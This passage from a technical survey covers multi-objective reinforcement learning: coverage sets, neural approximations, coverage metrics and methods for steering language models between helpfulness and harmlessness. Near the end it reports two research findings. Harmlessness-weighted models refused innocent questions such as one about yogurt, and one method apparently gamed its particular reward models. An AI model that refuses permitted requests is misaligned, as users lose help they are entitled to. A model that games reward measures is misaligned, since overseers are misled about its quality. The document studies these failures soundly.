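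The maximum size of the front grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Mandow and colleagues bound it by noting that, among value vectors that match on all objectives but one, only the vector with the highest level on the remaining objective can be undominated. If each objective has ten distinguishable levels, this bound is 10^(k−1) vectors for k objectives, or 10 for two objectives, 1,000 for four and 10⁹ for ten. The largest fronts that can occur have 10, 670 and about 430 million vectors, respectively. A committee would need almost 14 years to consider 430 million vectors for one second each.

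A particular problem may have far fewer undominated vectors, especially if some objectives tend to rise and fall together, but the hospital cannot count on this. Adding an objective whenever the staff have a reason to keep a policy, as advised earlier, can therefore make the exact set impossible to compute, as well as harder to read.

### When a set is cheaper than repeated retraining

Computing a set takes extra work only once, as Roijers and colleagues note in their survey. Whether this saves work overall depends on the size of the set and how often the weights change. OLS needed five solves for the robot. If the hospital revised its weights every morning and retrained each time, it would have done more work than OLS by the sixth morning. In general, for two objectives, computing a CCS of size N saves work after about 2N − 1 changes of weights.

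Narrowing the range of weights reduces the computation further. If the hospital knows that its weight on deliveries will stay between 0.4 and 0.6, OLS can start at those two values instead of 0 and 1. C is best at both, so by the straight-line argument it is also best everywhere between them. OLS therefore needs only two solves, and the hospital never has to retrain when its weights change within that range.

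When the set is large, retraining as the weights change takes less work than computing the whole set exactly. A problem with three objectives and 10,000 corners needs at least 10,000 solves with OLS, and a city that retrained its timetable once a day would take 27 years to do as much work. The city should retrain when the weights change or compute an approximate set. But if it needs a new policy faster than it can retrain, it may reasonably compute a large set in advance, even if it will never use most of the policies.

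When nobody can state any weights, the alternative to computing a set is usually to tune them by trial and error, which also takes one solve per round. If the staff have time to look at only five policies, they may as well use OLS to choose the five weightings, because it also bounds how much a missing policy could improve any weighted sum. This argument doesn't extend to Pareto coverage sets in general, because they can be much larger than the CCS and each solve is harder. A compromise that takes less computation is to compute the CCS first and then use IPRO's targets to search only the gaps that interest the staff, such as the one between B and C that contains D.

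All these calculations assume that only the weights change. If the hospital moves a ward or replaces the robot's motors, the transition probabilities or rewards change, and every value vector in the set may be wrong. The old policies can serve as starting points for new training, but the hospital has to recompute the set before relying on it again. A ward that changes its layout every month may get little use from an exact set, even if its priorities change every day.

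## Approximating the set with neural networks and testing its coverage

The exact methods store an entry for every state, but most practical problems have far too many states. A robot that navigates by camera, for example, may never see the same image twice. Researchers therefore use neural networks, which can estimate the value of a new situation from similar ones in their training data. Many also replace the list of stored policies with a preference-conditioned policy, a single network that takes the weights as an input and changes its behaviour with them. The AMOR controller that Alegre and colleagues trained to imitate human motion works this way. With such a network, the hospital staff would set the weights instead of picking a policy from a list. But the network doesn't store the policies separately, so researchers have to test it at different weights to find out what the coverage set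 contains.

### Earlier designs

Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, introduced envelope Q-learning. Their network takes the state and a list of weights w, and gives one value per objective for every action. Simpler methods update the estimate for w using only what the network has learned for w. The envelope update also searches what it has learned for every other list of weights w′:

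Q(s, a, w) ← R(s, a) + γQ(s′, a′, w′), with a′ and w′ chosen to maximise w · Q(s′, a′, w′)

Suppose training at a weight of 0.6 on deliveries has found policy C, but at 0.5 the network still leads to A. The envelope update can use C at 0.5 immediately, whereas a simpler method would have to find C again. Yang and colleagues prove that each exact update multiplies the largest error in the weighted scores by at most γ, so the scores converge to the best possible ones for every weighted sum. The proof does not apply to the network, for which they consider a search over all weights infeasible. The method is designed to find only a convex coverage set, which does not require D.

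*Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2020) introduces PGMORL, which trains a population of separate networks that take only the state as input. PGMORL fits a curve to past training results to predict how much each policy would improve under each candidate weighting, then trains the policies with the weightings predicted to improve the front most. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) classifies it as a weighted-sum method. However, PGMORL also archives every undominated policy that appears during training, so it could keep a policy like D if training happened to produce one.

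PGMORL is not guaranteed to find the whole front. Hu and Luo (2024), in *PA2D-MORL*, argue that its predictions may be inaccurate and that it can get stuck for long periods. They instead calculate a direction that improves all objectives at once, and later fine-tune the policies on either side of the largest gaps in the front. According to *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025), datasets that other researchers built with PGMORL often contain suboptimal behaviour for the same reason.

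Xu and colleagues also found that their best policies fell into separate families with quite different network parameters. They concluded that one continuous family cannot represent the whole set well. A preference-conditioned network could still work, because its behaviour can change sharply with the preference while its parameters stay fixed, but the finding suggests that the function it must learn is difficult.

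*Pareto Conditioned Networks* replaces the weights with a target. The network takes the state, the total reward that the user wants on each objective, and the number of steps in which to collect it. It is trained on recorded runs, much like an image classifier. For each step, the inputs are the state, the rewards collected in the rest of the run, and the number of steps that remained, and the correct label is the action taken. When the agent acts, it subtracts each reward it receives from the target. The staff could therefore ask for (4, 7) and get D. On a submarine problem with ten undominated outcomes, most of which no weighted sum can find, this method recovered all ten and its two competitors did not. The evidence is entirely experimental, and the training rule is weak when outcomes depend on chance, because the network learns a risky short cut that succeeded once by luck as the way to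 get a good result.

*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) offers stronger guarantees. Its method, GPI-LS, trains for one list of weights at a time and, like Optimistic Linear Support, considers only corner weights. It picks the corner where combining the stored policies is certain to bring an improvement, whereas Optimistic Linear Support picks the one where improvement could be largest. In each state, the combined policy takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy, given the current weights, and a theorem shows that it does at least as well as each of them. If the underlying learner always finds a best policy, GPI-LS finds a convex coverage set after finitely many rounds. If the learner's policies are only within ε of the best, the set is also within ε of the best at every weight.

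They also bound the loss before the set is complete. For new weights w, the combined policy falls short of the best one by at most

(2/(1 − γ)) × (r × d + δ)

where r is the greatest length of any reward vector, d is the distance from w to the nearest weights already trained, and δ is the largest error in the trained policies. With γ = 0.9, r = 1, d = 0.1 and no error, the bound is 2, when no policy can score more than 10. This is loose, but nobody needs to know the true front to calculate it. The neural version takes the state, action and weights as inputs, and like the others that use weights it assumes a weighted sum.

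### A single network for the whole front

Weighted sums make a preference-conditioned network hard to train because a small change in the weights can abruptly change the best policy. The hospital robot's best policy switches from B, at (0, 10), to C, at (7, 6), as the weight on deliveries rises past 4/11. At exactly 4/11, B, C and every mixture of the two tie, so the network has no single correct answer to learn.

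In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, from May 2026, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii avoid the jump by using a smooth version of the Tchebycheff function:

u(V, w) = −τ log( Σᵢ exp( wᵢ(Iᵢ − Vᵢ)/τ ) )

Here I is an ideal point that no policy exceeds on any objective, and τ sets the amount of smoothing. The largest weighted shortfall from I determines nearly all of the score when τ is small, as in the ordinary Tchebycheff function, but with a large τ the function ranks policies much as a weighted sum does. With an ideal point of (10, 10) and weights of 1/3 on deliveries and 2/3 on quiet, D ranks first among the robot's single policies at τ = 1, scoring −2.69 to C's −2.84. At τ = 3, C ranks first, scoring −4.03 to D's −4.08.

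Kubo and colleagues allow random policies, which can reach the average of any two attainable value vectors. This makes the best vector unique. If two different vectors tied for best, their average would have a strictly higher utility than either because the exponential function curves upwards, so neither would be the best. The best vector is also Pareto-optimal, since the utility rises with every objective. Conversely, every Pareto-optimal vector is best for some positive weights.

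They then prove that the best vector moves continuously as the weights change, provided that each weight stays above some fixed positive minimum. A small change in the weights changes the slopes of the utility function only slightly, and the function curves enough that a slight change in slope can't move its highest point far. For the robot with τ = 0.1, the difference from a weighted sum is large:

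| Weight on deliveries | Best under a weighted sum | Best under the smooth function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | (0, 10) | (4.84, 7.23) |
| 0.38 | (7, 6) | (5.18, 7.04) |

The theorem limits how fast the vector can move as the weights change, but the limit can be too high to be informative. With an ideal point of (11, 11), τ = 1 and a minimum weight of 0.1, the formula in the proof allows the vector to move about 65 million times as far as the weights do. Judging by the table, it moves much less in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

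The method also won't return D. At weights of 1/3 and 2/3 with τ = 0.1, it returns a mixture of B and C that averages (4.65, 7.34), which dominates D. Like the earlier mixtures, this one doesn't suit a hospital that needs four deliveries and a quiet score of 7 every night, because it meets those requirements only on average.

To find the best vector for given weights, Kubo and colleagues repeat four steps:

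1. Calculate the value vector of the current policy.
2. Find how much one more unit of each objective would raise the utility at that point.
3. Use these amounts as temporary weights, which turn the list of rewards into a single reward.
4. Improve the policy for that reward, with a penalty for moving far from the current policy.

The last step multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with its estimated value:

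new π(a | s) ∝ old π(a | s) × exp( Q(s, a)/α )

where Q includes the penalty and a larger α makes the change smaller. The penalty matters because the temporary weights can swing widely. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3 and τ = 1, an extra point of quiet is worth 10.6 times as much as an extra delivery when the current policy is C. When the current policy is B, an extra delivery is worth 14 times as much as a point of quiet. Without the penalty, the robot could switch back and forth between extremes instead of settling on a compromise. With it, the guaranteed limit on the remaining loss in utility halves each time the number of rounds doubles.

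All these proofs are for tabular problems, which have finitely many states and actions and an exact entry for each. They do not cover the neural version, in which one network chooses actions from the state and the weights, and another estimates a value for each objective. The neural version also calculates the temporary weights from the estimated future rewards in each state instead of from the policy's overall value vector.

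In a large problem nobody knows the ideal point, so the program estimates it from the highest rewards in recent data, and this estimate affects what the weights mean. If the estimate for deliveries were 20 instead of 10, the best vector at weights of 1/3 and 2/3 would change from (4.65, 7.34) to (7.92, 4.17). This does little harm if the staff choose by looking at results. But if someone sets the weights in advance, the program may pick a policy they would have rejected.

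### Measuring what a set covers

Hypervolume is the most common test of a set. It measures the region of value vectors that lie above a chosen reference point and that some policy in the set equals or beats on every objective. With two objectives, each policy contributes a rectangle between the reference point and its value vector, and the hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together. For the robot's four undominated policies, it is 46 with a reference point of (0, 0) and 346 with (−10, −10). The reference point also determines how much each policy matters:

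| Policy deleted | Area lost with (0, 0) | Area lost with (−10, −10) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 |
| B | 0 | 30 |
| C | 18 | 18 |
| D | 4 | 4 |

With the nearer reference point, an algorithm could miss both A and B without losing any hypervolume, even though these are the policies for people who care mainly about one objective. With the farther one, A and B contribute the most hypervolume. Nothing about the ward determines which point to use. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* adds that with many objectives, a single extra policy can greatly change the hypervolume, and users can't easily tell what such a change means for them.

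Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring policies. To calculate it for N policies, we sort the values on each objective separately, square the gaps between neighbouring values, add up the squares over all objectives and divide by N − 1. Lower is better. The robot's four policies have a sparsity of 26.7, which rises to 55 without D. If we delete A and B instead, it falls to 10, because C and D are close together. A set can therefore score well on sparsity by covering only a small part of the front, so researchers usually report it alongside hypervolume.

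Expected utility is closer to what users care about. It is the score of the best policy in the set for each possible weighting, averaged over an assumed distribution of weights. Worst-case utility loss is the largest gap, over all weights, between the score of the best policy that exists and that of the best policy in the set.

A newer measure, abandoned preference mass, is the share of weightings for which a set delivers less than 90 percent of the utility of a baseline set (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026, *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*). The measure makes sense only if the baseline's utility is positive, since 90 percent of −10 is −9, which is better than the baseline.

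The next table shows how three possible sets for the robot score on these measures, with weighted sums as the utility functions and A, B and C together as the baseline.

| Set | Expected utility, weights from 0 to 1 | Expected utility, weights from 0.4 to 0.6 | Worst-case loss | Abandoned preference mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 7.73 | 6.50 | 0 | 0% |
| A and B | 7.50 | 5.50 | 1.5 | 17% |
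| C alone | 6.50 | 6.50 | 4 | 55% |

A set of two extreme policies is better than the compromise alone if every weight from 0 to 1 on deliveries is equally likely, but the compromise is better by one point if the weights lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The uniform distribution assumes that a hospital is as likely to put 95 percent of the weight on deliveries as 50 percent, though researchers often use it because it seems neutral. A designer who uses this test to decide which algorithm to run, or when to stop training, has already judged whose preferences matter most. PGMORL includes such a judgement in training, because it picks its next tasks by their predicted effect on hypervolume and sparsity.

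Including D would change nothing in the table, because no weighted sum ranks it first. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* suggests a test that would take D into account. For each policy on the true front, we find the smallest ε such that some policy in the set is at most ε worse on every objective, then average these values. If the set lacks only D, the closest substitute is C, which is one point worse on quiet, so the average over the four policies is 0.25. This test assumes that each policy on the front is equally likely to be somebody's favourite, which is also a judgement about people. Worst-case loss doesn't require assumptions about how likely each preference is, but it still depends on which weights we allow, and a single missing policy can give a nearly complete set a bad score. Both tests require the true front, or at least its best scores, so researchers can calculate them exactly only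 on problems they have already solved.

Kubo and colleagues compared six methods on eight tasks with two to six objectives, training each method for 2 million steps from eight random starts. Their method ranked first on both hypervolume and expected utility, but its lead was much smaller on expected utility. On hypervolume, its average rank was 1.75, where 1 is best, followed by 3.00 for their own simpler variant and 3.75 for the best outside method. On expected utility, its average rank was 3.12, and the others ranged from 3.38 to 3.88. Random ordering would give every method an average of 3.5, and the margins of error overlap, so the expected utility result is weak evidence of an advantage. If that test used weighted sums, as is common, the policies between the corners could not have raised the score.

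They set the reference point for hypervolume to the lowest value that any method produced on each objective at any stage of training. Very poor early results would lower that point and give the extreme policies more weight. They also tested the simpler variant on eight robot-control tasks with continuous actions. Among four methods that learn without a model of the environment, it tied for first on hypervolume and came a close second on expected utility. Among three that learn such a model, it came first on both.

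### Preference coverage collapse

A preference-conditioned network has to learn many behaviours from limited experience, so designers look for ways to reuse data. One idea comes from training robots to reach a goal. If a robot aims for one spot and ends up at another, the program can relabel the second spot as the goal, so that the record shows a successful attempt. Similarly, a program can replace the weights it requested with the trade-off the agent achieved.

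Suppose the program requests a weight of 0.2 on deliveries, and the hospital robot makes 7 deliveries and scores 6 for quiet. Relabelling divides each result by their total, 13, and records the requested weight on deliveries as 0.54. But an achieved trade-off may be one that nobody would aim for. Bonin and colleagues give the example of a simulated one-legged hopper that should balance speed against energy but falls over after a few steps. Relabelling records the result of those steps as the trade-off the user wanted. After many such falls, the training data cover only the narrow range of trade-offs that the hopper happened to achieve.

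They first found a simpler fault in the standard formula, which sets negative results to zero. An objective that only records penalties, such as one for energy use, can therefore never receive weight. On the four tasks with such an objective, between 86 and 100 percent of the new labels were uninformative. They rescaled the results to remove this fault, then ran four learning methods on nine tasks, with and without relabelling. Relabelling harmed 19 of the 36 combinations, improved one, and made no clear difference to the other 16. The worst loss of expected utility was about four standard deviations. In the 19 harmed combinations, abandoned preference mass averaged 69 percent.

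Bonin and colleagues tested whether noise in the achieved trade-offs caused the harm. Less noisy labels recovered only 7 percent of the loss. The network's prediction errors were also smaller on relabelled data in 34 of the 36 combinations, so the harmed networks had fitted their new labels well. The amount of relabelling mattered more. On one hopper task, relabelling half the records did no harm, relabelling three quarters did some, and relabelling all of them caused a loss of 3.5 standard deviations. This supports their explanation that the harm comes from losing the original requests. The abandoned preference mass is weaker support because it comes from the same final policies as expected utility. They acknowledge that it redescribes the loss and is not an independent explanation.

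Their remedy is to mix the two labels:

weights used = 0.75 × requested weights + 0.25 × achieved weights

In the robot example, the label becomes 0.28 instead of 0.54. Even if the robot ran C every night, requests from 0 to 1 would still produce labels from 0.13 to 0.88, so the network would keep training on most of the range. With the same mixture everywhere, 16 of the 19 harmed combinations returned to their original level, and abandoned preference mass in the harmed group fell from 69 to 6 percent. The one combination that relabelling had improved improved further, but one previously unaffected combination got worse. The study covers only tasks with two or three objectives.

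The results are evidence against only some forms of relabelling. *PD-MORL* (2022) also attaches new weights to old records, but as Bonin and colleagues point out, it draws those weights independently of what the agent achieved. Yang and colleagues likewise train on randomly drawn weights.

If the hospital's network collapsed onto C during training, the staff could still turn the dial, but every setting would give 7 deliveries and a quiet score of 6. At a weight of 0.1 on deliveries, C's weighted score would be 6.1, while B's would be 9. The staff would have no way of knowing that B exists, so they might reasonably conclude that the robot can't be any quieter and buy carpets for the corridors.

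A network can behave differently at different weightings and still have a problem. In one harmed hopper combination, the policies stayed diverse but became worse at every weighting, so the abandoned preference mass was 100 percent. Counting the different trade-offs would not have revealed this. A more reliable check is to pick a few weightings, including some near the extremes, train an ordinary single-reward agent for each and compare its score with the network's. If the single-reward agent does much better at any of them, the network is missing a better policy that the staff could have had.

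### More objectives

Most of this evidence comes from simulated problems with two to four objectives. *PCHC* (2026) applies a preference-conditioned policy to a humanoid robot in simulation and in the real world, and describes earlier work on robot control as limited to toy scenarios. That description slightly understates the earlier work, since AMOR's designers had already used it to adjust a real robot's movements.

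A few studies test more objectives. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* includes problems with four, six and nine. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* uses a grid world that can have any number of dimensions, with one objective for each, and tests up to nine. One competing method, which trains a separate policy for each direction, required too much computation beyond five objectives. Another matched or beat the conditioned network on the worst-case test with up to four objectives, but did much worse with more.

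Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, handle sixteen objectives by compressing the list of rewards before the learning algorithm uses it. Their test problem is a road junction with sixteen incoming lanes, where each objective is to reduce the waiting time in one lane. They multiply the list of rewards r by a table of numbers A to get a shorter list, Ar, with four entries. The numbers in A are all positive and each row adds up to 1, so each new reward is a weighted average of the original sixteen. A second network estimates the original rewards from the short list, and the program adjusts A during training to make those estimates as accurate as possible.

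Because the numbers are positive, a policy that dominates another on the original objectives also has a higher value on every compressed objective. So a policy that is undominated after compression was undominated before it. Standard compression methods allow negative numbers, which can reward an agent for making some lane worse. When Park and Sung dropped the requirement that the numbers be positive, the hypervolume fell to zero.

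With the requirement in place, compression increased the hypervolume of envelope Q-learning 38-fold on the junction and 8-fold on a lunar landing task, where it reduced five objectives to three. These factors make the improvement sound larger than it is because volume grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A sixteen-dimensional box has 38 times the volume if each side is only 26 percent longer. Still, the improvement is substantial, and the compressed version also left much smaller gaps between policies.

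Every policy that is best for some weighting of the compressed objectives is Pareto-optimal, but many Pareto-optimal policies may not be best for any such weighting. Park and Sung assume that the objectives are correlated, so a short list can retain most of the information. They describe the compression as narrowing the range of preferences the agent has to consider.

Suppose the hospital adds distance from patients as a third objective and the program compresses the three into two:

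first new reward = 0.7 × deliveries + 0.1 × quiet + 0.2 × distance
second new reward = 0.1 × deliveries + 0.7 × quiet + 0.2 × distance

Distance always gets a weight of 0.2, whatever weights the staff put on the two new rewards. If a patient were injured and the staff wanted to raise it to 0.5, they could not, even though every policy available to them would be Pareto-optimal. This may not matter if the robot's distance from patients has always risen and fallen with its quietness, because more weight on quietness would then have much the same effect. But the correlation comes from the policies that the robot tried during training. If it had always slowed down near patients, it would have been both quiet and distant, and no one could tell from the data that it could also be noisy at a safe distance.

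Designers can check for this by using A to calculate the weights each dial setting puts on the original objectives, then seeing whether any setting comes close to the weights they expect people to want. They can also fix part of A by hand, for example by adding a third new reward that gives distance a weight of 0.98 and each other objective 0.01. The compression would then save nothing in this small example, but with sixteen objectives the hospital could protect the two or three that matter most and let the program combine the rest.

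## Language models whose trade-offs are set after training

Large language models have billions of parameters, so training a separate one for each policy is impractical. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy. Developers often finish training with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of replies, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. A developer who cares about several qualities can train a reward model for each. The usual pair is helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict because a refusal is often both the safest reply and the least useful one.

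Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained a small model separately for each of eleven weightings of these two qualities. This took 102 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, and serving all eleven would require storing a separate trained version for each. Since 2023, researchers have looked for ways to get a model for any weighting from one or a few training runs.

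### Averaging the parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one specialist for each reward, all from the same pre-trained model, and then average their parameters:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ

Here θᵢ lists the parameters of the specialist for reward i. The method relies on two working hypotheses, that the averaged model scores at least as well on every reward as the average of the specialists' scores, and that the averaged models form a Pareto coverage set.

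A small invented case shows that the first can hold without the second. Suppose a model has only two parameters, a and b, and its rewards are

helpfulness = 10 − 9(a − 1)² − (b − 1)²
harmlessness = 10 − a² − 9b²

The helpful specialist ends up at (1, 1) and scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. The harmless specialist ends up at (0, 0) and scores 0 and 10. Their equal average, (0.5, 0.5), scores 7.5 on both, well above the 5 that the first hypothesis requires. The averaged model is a reasonable compromise, but it isn't on the Pareto front, because a model trained directly on equal weights would reach (0.9, 0.1) and score 9.1 on both. Helpfulness depends mostly on a and harmlessness mostly on b, so the best compromise sets a close to the best value for helpfulness and b close to the best value for harmlessness, while averaging sets both halfway. If both rewards were equally sensitive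 to both parameters, averaging would be optimal at every weight.

Rame and colleagues compared averaging the specialists' parameters with retraining for each weighting, using a 7-billion-parameter model trained to summarise text. Averaging did about as well as retraining. On a version of hypervolume where lower is better, averaging scored 0.367 and retraining 0.340 on news, while on Reddit posts they scored 1.176 and 1.186. The method depends on the specialists' shared starting point, which keeps their parameters close together, and it fails for networks trained from scratch.

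Even a specialist, a model trained on only one reward, may not be on the Pareto front. In a test with two reward models for the beauty of images, mixing 10 or 20 percent of one specialist into the other improved both scores, so the unmixed specialist was dominated.

### Giving the weights to one model

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) use supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. They score every reply in a dataset with each reward model, write the scores into the prompt, and train the model to reproduce the reply. Like a Pareto conditioned network, the model learns which behaviour goes with which results. They then generate new replies with the model and train it further on the better ones.

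A user supplies weights, which the program has to convert into target scores. If objective i has scores from mᵢ to Mᵢ in the data, and there are n objectives, the target is

Mᵢ if wᵢ ≥ 1/n, and otherwise mᵢ + nwᵢ(Mᵢ − mᵢ)

With weights of 0.3 on harmlessness and 0.7 on helpfulness, the prompt sets the targets at the highest helpfulness in the data and at harmlessness 60 percent of the way up its range. With equal weights, it sets both targets at the highest score, which may be impossible to achieve, so the model has to extrapolate. Training this model took 153 GPU hours, against 623 for rewarded soups and 1,477 for retraining at five weightings. Retraining consistently beat rewarded soups in this comparison, a less favourable result for averaging than Rame and colleagues reported.

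Kaiwen Wang and colleagues' conditioned language policies, also from 2024, put the weights into the network itself. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as injecting them into the attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to one another. Methods of this kind draw random weights w during training and maximise the average weighted score,

E[ w₁V₁(π_w) + w₂V₂(π_w) + … + wₙVₙ(π_w) ]

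where π_w is the model's behaviour when it receives w, and E is the average over the weights drawn.

### Combining models while they write

Parameter averaging merges the specialists before they write anything. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, keep them separate and combine their predictions at every step. Their program picks the next token that maximises

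p₁(token)^w₁ × p₂(token)^w₂ × … × pₙ(token)^wₙ

where pᵢ is the probability that specialist i gives the token. Suppose someone asks whether a mountain path is safe in winter, and the specialists give these invented probabilities for the first word:

| First word | Helpful specialist | Harmless specialist | Product at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Maybe | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
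| No | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The reply begins with "Maybe", which neither specialist would have picked alone. If the weight on helpfulness rises to 0.8, "Yes" wins by 0.37 to 0.31.

Developers usually penalise a model for drifting from its starting point during training. If each specialist is the best possible model for its reward under that penalty, then multiplying the probabilities of whole replies in this way, and rescaling them to add up to 1, gives the best model for the weighted sum of the rewards. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one token at a time may do worse. They also prove that, under the same penalty, parameter averaging may be unable to produce the best model for some weights, just as no average in the two-parameter case reaches (0.9, 0.1). With equal weights on three objectives, their method scored 12.8 percent higher than averaging.

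But every specialist has to run for every token. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) cites this computation, and the storage needed for several models, as reasons to train a single one. Its method trains the model so that the replies reveal as much as possible about the weights the model received. Other successors leave one language model unchanged and use reward scores to steer its choice of tokens. Early versions needed a reward model for each objective, and later ones use a single reward model that takes the weights as an input.

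### Comparisons from 2026

Lee and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same 7-billion-parameter model. Their own method, MAESTRO, states the weights in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and trains by reinforcement learning on the weighted score. The choice of training weights mattered a great deal. Sampling mostly balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the front for humour and helpfulness collapsed until they sampled more extreme ones. MAESTRO therefore keeps shifting its training towards the weights on which the current model performs worst.

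The table also includes Bone Soups, which trains specialist models on skewed mixtures of the rewards before merging them, and Panacea, which builds the preference weights into every layer of the model. Higher hypervolume is better, and the training times are for models trained on harmlessness and helpfulness.

| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness |
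|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 8.79 | 5.54 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 6.98 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 6.60 | 4.55 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.72 | 4.46 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.59 | 8.87 |

At the weighting where it did worst, MAESTRO scored 0.76 for harmlessness and helpfulness, and its best rival scored 0.41. On summaries, its lead in hypervolume shrank to almost nothing (1.478, against 1.470 for Bone Soups).

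Rewards-in-Context lost to rewarded soups in Lee and colleagues' tests, although it had won in its inventors' own tests. Each team runs its rivals' methods itself, so some caution about all these rankings seems wise. Lee and colleagues also rescored the replies with reward models that none of the methods had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the front from Rewards-in-Context shrank badly, which suggests that it had learned to score well on particular reward models more than to improve the qualities they are meant to measure.

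Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, return to mixing parameters. Their method, LambdaMix, keeps the original parameters W₀ fixed and trains a small set of changes, called an adapter, for each objective:

W(w) = W₀ + c(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

Here D₁ and D₂ are the adapters and c is a constant. Rewarded soups trains its specialists separately and relies on them mixing well afterward. LambdaMix trains the adapters together in many mixtures and rewards each mixture according to the same weights that produced it.

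The experiments covered four models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. With Qwen3.5-9B, moving the weight from one end of its range to the other changed the average helpfulness score by 1.93 points, compared with 0.30 for the most responsive of four other methods that give the weights to the model. When training varied only the mixture or only the reward weights, the change was at most 0.14, so training apparently has to vary both. The method used one training run and 32,000 replies, while five separately trained specialists used 160,000. On Olmo 3 7B, however, a system that routes between specialist adapters had a higher hypervolume.

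### Whether the result is a coverage set

Researchers have tested only a small sample of the possible weightings. With two objectives, Lee and colleagues tested eleven weightings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Karouzos and Aletras tested the same eleven, and *Beyond Compromise* (2026) shows how scores change as the weights go from 0.1 to 0.9. With three objectives, steps of 0.1 would give 66 weightings, and Lee and colleagues tested 13 of them.

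On helpfulness and harmlessness, ten of LambdaMix's eleven settings on Qwen3.5-9B were undominated by the others, compared with five when the weights were only written into the prompt. On maths problems with extra formatting instructions, all eleven settings of the 27-billion-parameter model were undominated. Increasing the weight on accuracy raised correct answers from 47 to 95 percent but lowered compliance with the instructions from 98 to 75 percent. The results were weaker when the models had to rewrite comments to hide personal details, and in one version five weightings gave the same pair of scores.

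A setting can beat all its neighbours and still be far from the true front. Matching a specialist trained for the same weighting doesn't prove that a set is complete either, because the specialist itself may not be on the front. With equal weights on Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, while the better of two specialists trained for those weights scored 5.04 and 7.75, so that specialist was not on the front. Rame and colleagues concede that the true front is unknown in real applications and has to be defined relative to a training procedure.

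Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define a further test. A model is steerable to a family of scalarizations if, for every f and f′ in the family,

f(model set to f) ≥ f(model set to f′)

No other setting should serve users better than the one they asked for. LambdaMix narrowly fails this test if we apply the weights to its published scores. With helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally, the equal setting totals 14.07 points, while the setting with 0.4 on helpfulness totals 14.12. Between these two settings, a user should prefer the equal one only if their own weight on helpfulness is above about 0.61. The gap could be noise, but there is also a reason to expect one. Training rescales each reward by how much it varies among replies to the same prompt, so equal weights don't necessarily make a point of helpfulness count as much as a point of harmlessness. This matters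 little to people who adjust the setting until they like the replies, but more to a company that announces it weighs the two equally.

MAESTRO trains on weighted sums of the rewards, and LambdaMix on weighted sums of rescaled ones. Shi and colleagues combine already trained specialist models but also aim for the best model under a weighted sum, and Rame and colleagues' theoretical results cover only users whose utility is a weighted sum. At best, these four methods therefore give something like an approximate convex coverage set for particular reward models, rather than a Pareto coverage set. Choosing among the models at random could fill in the rest of the front on average, but somebody who asks one question gets one reply. In the replies Karouzos and Aletras show to a question about manipulation in marketing, the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8 as the weight on helpfulness rose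 from 0 to 0.5, then rose to 7.8 at a weight of 1.

A front can shrink to a point even when the method works. For one pair of summarization rewards, MAESTRO produced nearly identical summaries at every weighting, and even separately trained models differed only slightly. The two reward models ranked summaries almost independently, so there was little to trade off.

### Behaviour that nobody listed

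Changing a weight can also change behaviour that is not among the objectives. On one dataset, Lee and colleagues found that models set to favour harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, but a different harmlessness model penalised them. The problem affected every method they compared.

The length of replies probably changes too, so somebody who asks for fewer jokes may get longer answers. The humour reward in the same study favours brief, casual replies, while the helpfulness reward favours thorough ones. *Beyond Compromise* likewise reports more detailed replies as the weight on helpfulness rises.

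Combining models can also reduce ability. Shi and colleagues combined three public models, specialised in coding, safety and general quality. With equal weights, the mixture scored 22 on a coding test, while the original models scored 42, 26 and 27, although it beat all three on a reasoning test. With 0.75 of the weight on the coding specialist, the mixture's coding score rose to 45. Shi and colleagues could see the drop because they had run a coding test, so developers should test a range of abilities and habits at several settings, including abilities and habits that seem unrelated to the weights.

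### From three objectives to ten values

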